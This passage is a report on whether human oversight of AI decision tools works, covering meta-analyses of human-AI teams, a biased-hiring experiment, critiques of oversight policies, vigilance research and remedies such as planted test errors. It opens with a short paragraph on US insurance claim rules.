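State rules generally don't reach employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, even if they hire an insurer to process the claims. Most Americans insured through their job are in such plans. A Californian in one of these plans may therefore lack a neighbour's right to a clinician's decision, even if the same insurer processes both their claims with the same software. Federal rules do require these plans to consult a medical professional if a patient appeals against a denial that involved medical judgement. But few patients appeal. In plans sold on the federal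 insurance marketplace, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, according to the health research group KFF.

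## Do people who can intervene do so at the right moments?

People who can intervene often don't do so at the right moments. In experiments, people who get advice from AI usually do better than people working alone, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Some follow bad advice, and others override good advice. A rule such as Article 14 can give people the power to override outputs, but it can't ensure that they override the right ones.

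### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and AI did a task separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a doctor does with a sepsis warning.

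The same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The table gives effect sizes, which are differences in average performance divided by the spread of individual results. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A minus sign means the combination did worse.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
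| Combination compared with people alone | 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

One set of experiments in the 2024 analysis shows how both comparisons can be true. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that was also right 73% of the time by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

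The wider results fit this explanation. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, with an effect of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. This is awkward for human oversight because organisations often adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (0.19), though with only 34 results that could be due to chance. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Accepting or rejecting a fraud alert is a choice between fixed options, while revising a drafted letter is closer to creating something.

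The 2026 update suggests that the main findings still hold for newer AI. But peer-reviewed experiments take time to appear, so many tested models well behind today's best. If AI now outperforms people at more tasks, human intervention may lower accuracy in more cases. AI agents also found and read the studies for the update, and people checked only small samples of the agents' work.

The shortfall may also partly reflect how the comparison is made. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will make one of them score higher in any given experiment, and the combination then has to beat that lucky score. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare disasters.

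### Hiring with a fair AI and a biased one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work. They also received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back.

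The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality to predict how applicants would perform, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out both characteristics.

In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if they picked someone who had solved many sums or repaid a lot. Of these, 460 professionals had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

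The warning didn't make these participants more cautious. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as others were to follow the fair one, though neither group followed its AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, but the researchers caution that their tests may have overstated how well the AI would work on new applicants.

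This modest influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Their stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

In later interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants said more about how they made such decisions. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

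The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for quick choices with a few euros at stake. A real recruiter would have longer to think and could meet the applicants, but might also be under pressure from a manager to fill the vacancy quickly.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

If people often fail to correct AI, a rule that requires them to oversee it may do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which reviews 41 policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging which outputs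 are wrong.

Green gives examples of people trusting software too much and of people overriding it when they shouldn't. Police in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and kept people in jail unnecessarily.

Green also discusses a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court needed to ask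 whether it was good enough for that.

Oversight rules can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such an unreliable system into use.

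Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency would then have to let the public review the justification and get approval before going ahead.

Oversight does sometimes work. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine adds that drivers have taken over from automated cars in dangerous situations, and that millions of people have spotted false statements by chatbots. But its authors also ran an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They want oversight to be tested, which is close to Green's position.

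Another reply is to specify what makes an overseer effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* names four conditions: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when to do so, self-control (which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks) and the intention to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues argue that designers of oversight systems have neglected motivation. These conditions can explain why a particular overseer will fail, but someone still has to check whether overseers who meet them catch errors.

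Green's argument is also limited in scope, because by "human oversight" he means a person judging a particular prediction as it comes in, mostly in courts, police forces and welfare offices. It is a good reason not to rely on a caseworker to correct a biased score, but it is much weaker against an off switch on a cooling system, where an operator can see the temperature rising.

### Why people miss the moment

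Rare errors are hard to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for certain objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Reviewers of AI may have a sensible reason to become less suspicious as errors get rarer. Suppose a reviewer suspects 80% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, about 29% of those suspicions will be justified. If only 10 are wrong, about 4% will be. A reviewer who has been mistaken 24 times out of 25 will probably start to ignore their suspicions.

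Watching for a long time without acting makes this worse. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseeing AI often involves similar passive monitoring.

Overseers may also lack the information they need to learn from their interventions. A bank employee who overrides the AI and refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so even ten years of experience may make the employee more confident without improving their judgment.

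Some overseers see an error but can't do anything about it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an Indian ration shop that denied someone food under the country's Aadhaar identity system, where no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal. The book recommends telling overseers explicitly that they may override the system and making sure that overrides don't hurt their careers.

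Productivity targets can stop reviewers from using their formal authority to intervene. If a reviewer has to finish 60 cases an hour, spending five minutes on one doubtful case uses up the time for four others. A manager who wants fewer errors would have to lower the target or exclude difficult cases from it, because training in automation bias wouldn't give reviewers more time.

### Handover, error detection and joint performance

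The framework that Gaube and colleagues published in March 2026 judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It distinguishes three goals, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover:** a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits.
- **Error detection:** a person notices a bad output while the AI is still running, and decides whether to override it.
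- **Joint performance:** a person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, until the two together do better than either would alone.

The meta-analyses mainly measured how well people and AI perform together. Their disappointing results don't show that people are useless at handover, which often starts with an obvious failure or an alarm. But handover has its own difficulties. Drivers, for example, can need many seconds to take the wheel.

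Monitoring succeeds only if the right information reaches the overseer in time, the overseer notices it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action is feasible at that moment. If each of the five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. Improving just one, for instance with a clearer screen, may therefore achieve less than the screen's designers hope.

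Each of the framework's layers of oversight (real-time, systemic and compliance) needs its own powers. A radiologist can correct one report in real time, but can't retrain the software. If the same mistake keeps appearing, the radiologist must be able to alert the hospital's senior radiologists and safety staff, who can restrict or suspend the software. A regulator can withdraw approval of the software.

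### Four worked cases

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for four uses of AI. The table summarises real-time oversight in each.

| | Hiring | Air traffic control | Insulin delivery | Head scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Scores recorded interviews | Predicts flight paths and conflicts, and suggests solutions | Adjusts background insulin and suggests other doses | Flags possible bleeding and other urgent findings |
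| Who oversees it | A hiring manager | Controllers and supervisors | The patient or a carer | The radiologist |
| What can reveal an error | Poor sound or a faulty transcript | Radar, flight records and colleagues | Symptoms or a finger-prick test | The scan, earlier scans and the patient's history |
| What the overseer can do | Ignore the score | Change the plan or turn off the function | Change the dose or turn off automation | Override the finding or get a second opinion |
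| What can undermine oversight | Many applicants and little time | Heavy workload and unclear duties | Too many alarms, or trusting the device over symptoms | Too many alerts and time pressure |

The hiring manager has the most time per decision but probably the weakest evidence for judging whether the AI is wrong. A warning about bad sound can reveal that the software misheard an applicant, but if the recording is clear and the score is still unfair, the screen may show no sign of a problem. Controllers can check the AI's output against radar, and radiologists can check it against the scan. Patients can go by their own symptoms, but automation can mask these or make patients less watchful.

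The fallbacks differ even more. A company can postpone an interview, but a controller can't pause a flight, so many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system that does just enough to land every plane safely. A patient at home has to arrange their own backup.

Completing a template doesn't show that oversight works. Members of the research team filled in these four and didn't measure how many errors anyone caught. The insulin template describes the user's monitoring as "continuous and real-time", but notes that the system often runs while the user is asleep. Only the air traffic template has a section on how to evaluate the arrangements, with measures such as the number and severity of safety incidents.

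The templates can still help find gaps. An employer filling one in may discover, before using a hiring program, that it can't name anyone who would stop the program if it were faulty. If the employer can name someone, it has to run a test to find out whether that person would stop the program in time.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Some direct evidence supports having people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that made people think before accepting advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones. Deciding first also takes time, so it suits a loan application better than an overloaded power line. A bank could limit the delay by requiring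 this step for only one application in ten.

**Showing several options** has less evidence behind it. The short lists that helped people decide more accurately came with a statistical guarantee, which ordinary suggestions, such as the plans in TenneT's GridOptions, don't have.

Planting test errors is promising because reviewers then see errors more often. In a follow-up to the picture experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Wrong AI outputs may be harder to recognise than a gun, so other organisations would need to check whether the benefit carries over.

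Planted errors also measure how well oversight works, which may be their greatest value. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the measured catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, and someone has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before they affect a patient or an applicant.

**Practising without AI** mainly prepares people to take over when it fails. The evidence that people lose skills they don't use is stronger than the evidence on how much practice prevents the loss. An air traffic controller who can guide aircraft by hand is ready for a breakdown, but may still miss a subtly wrong prediction while the software is running. Organisations that need both abilities have to train and test them separately.

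**Monitoring aggregate results** can reveal errors that no individual reviewer could see. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study made nearly 17,000 choices, and the researchers found the bias only by analysing them together. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring both outcomes and overrides. If managers reject 12% of the women an AI recommends and 5% of the men, the company should look into the managers' decisions as well as the AI. Such figures led Amsterdam to abandon the model in its welfare trial. But they take time to collect, and by then some applicants will already have lost a job they should have got.

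It is uncertain whether more explanation of an AI's advice helps people intervene at the right moments. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from explanations, and Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. In the 2026 update, people's gains from AI were larger in experiments that included explanations, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

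Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than improving the reviewer. In the 2026 update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is also only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance, but it is consistent with the hotel review and bird results. A company could assign each kind of case to whichever has proved more accurate at it, the AI or people. It would then have to keep measuring the accuracy of both, because a new version of the AI could change which is more accurate.
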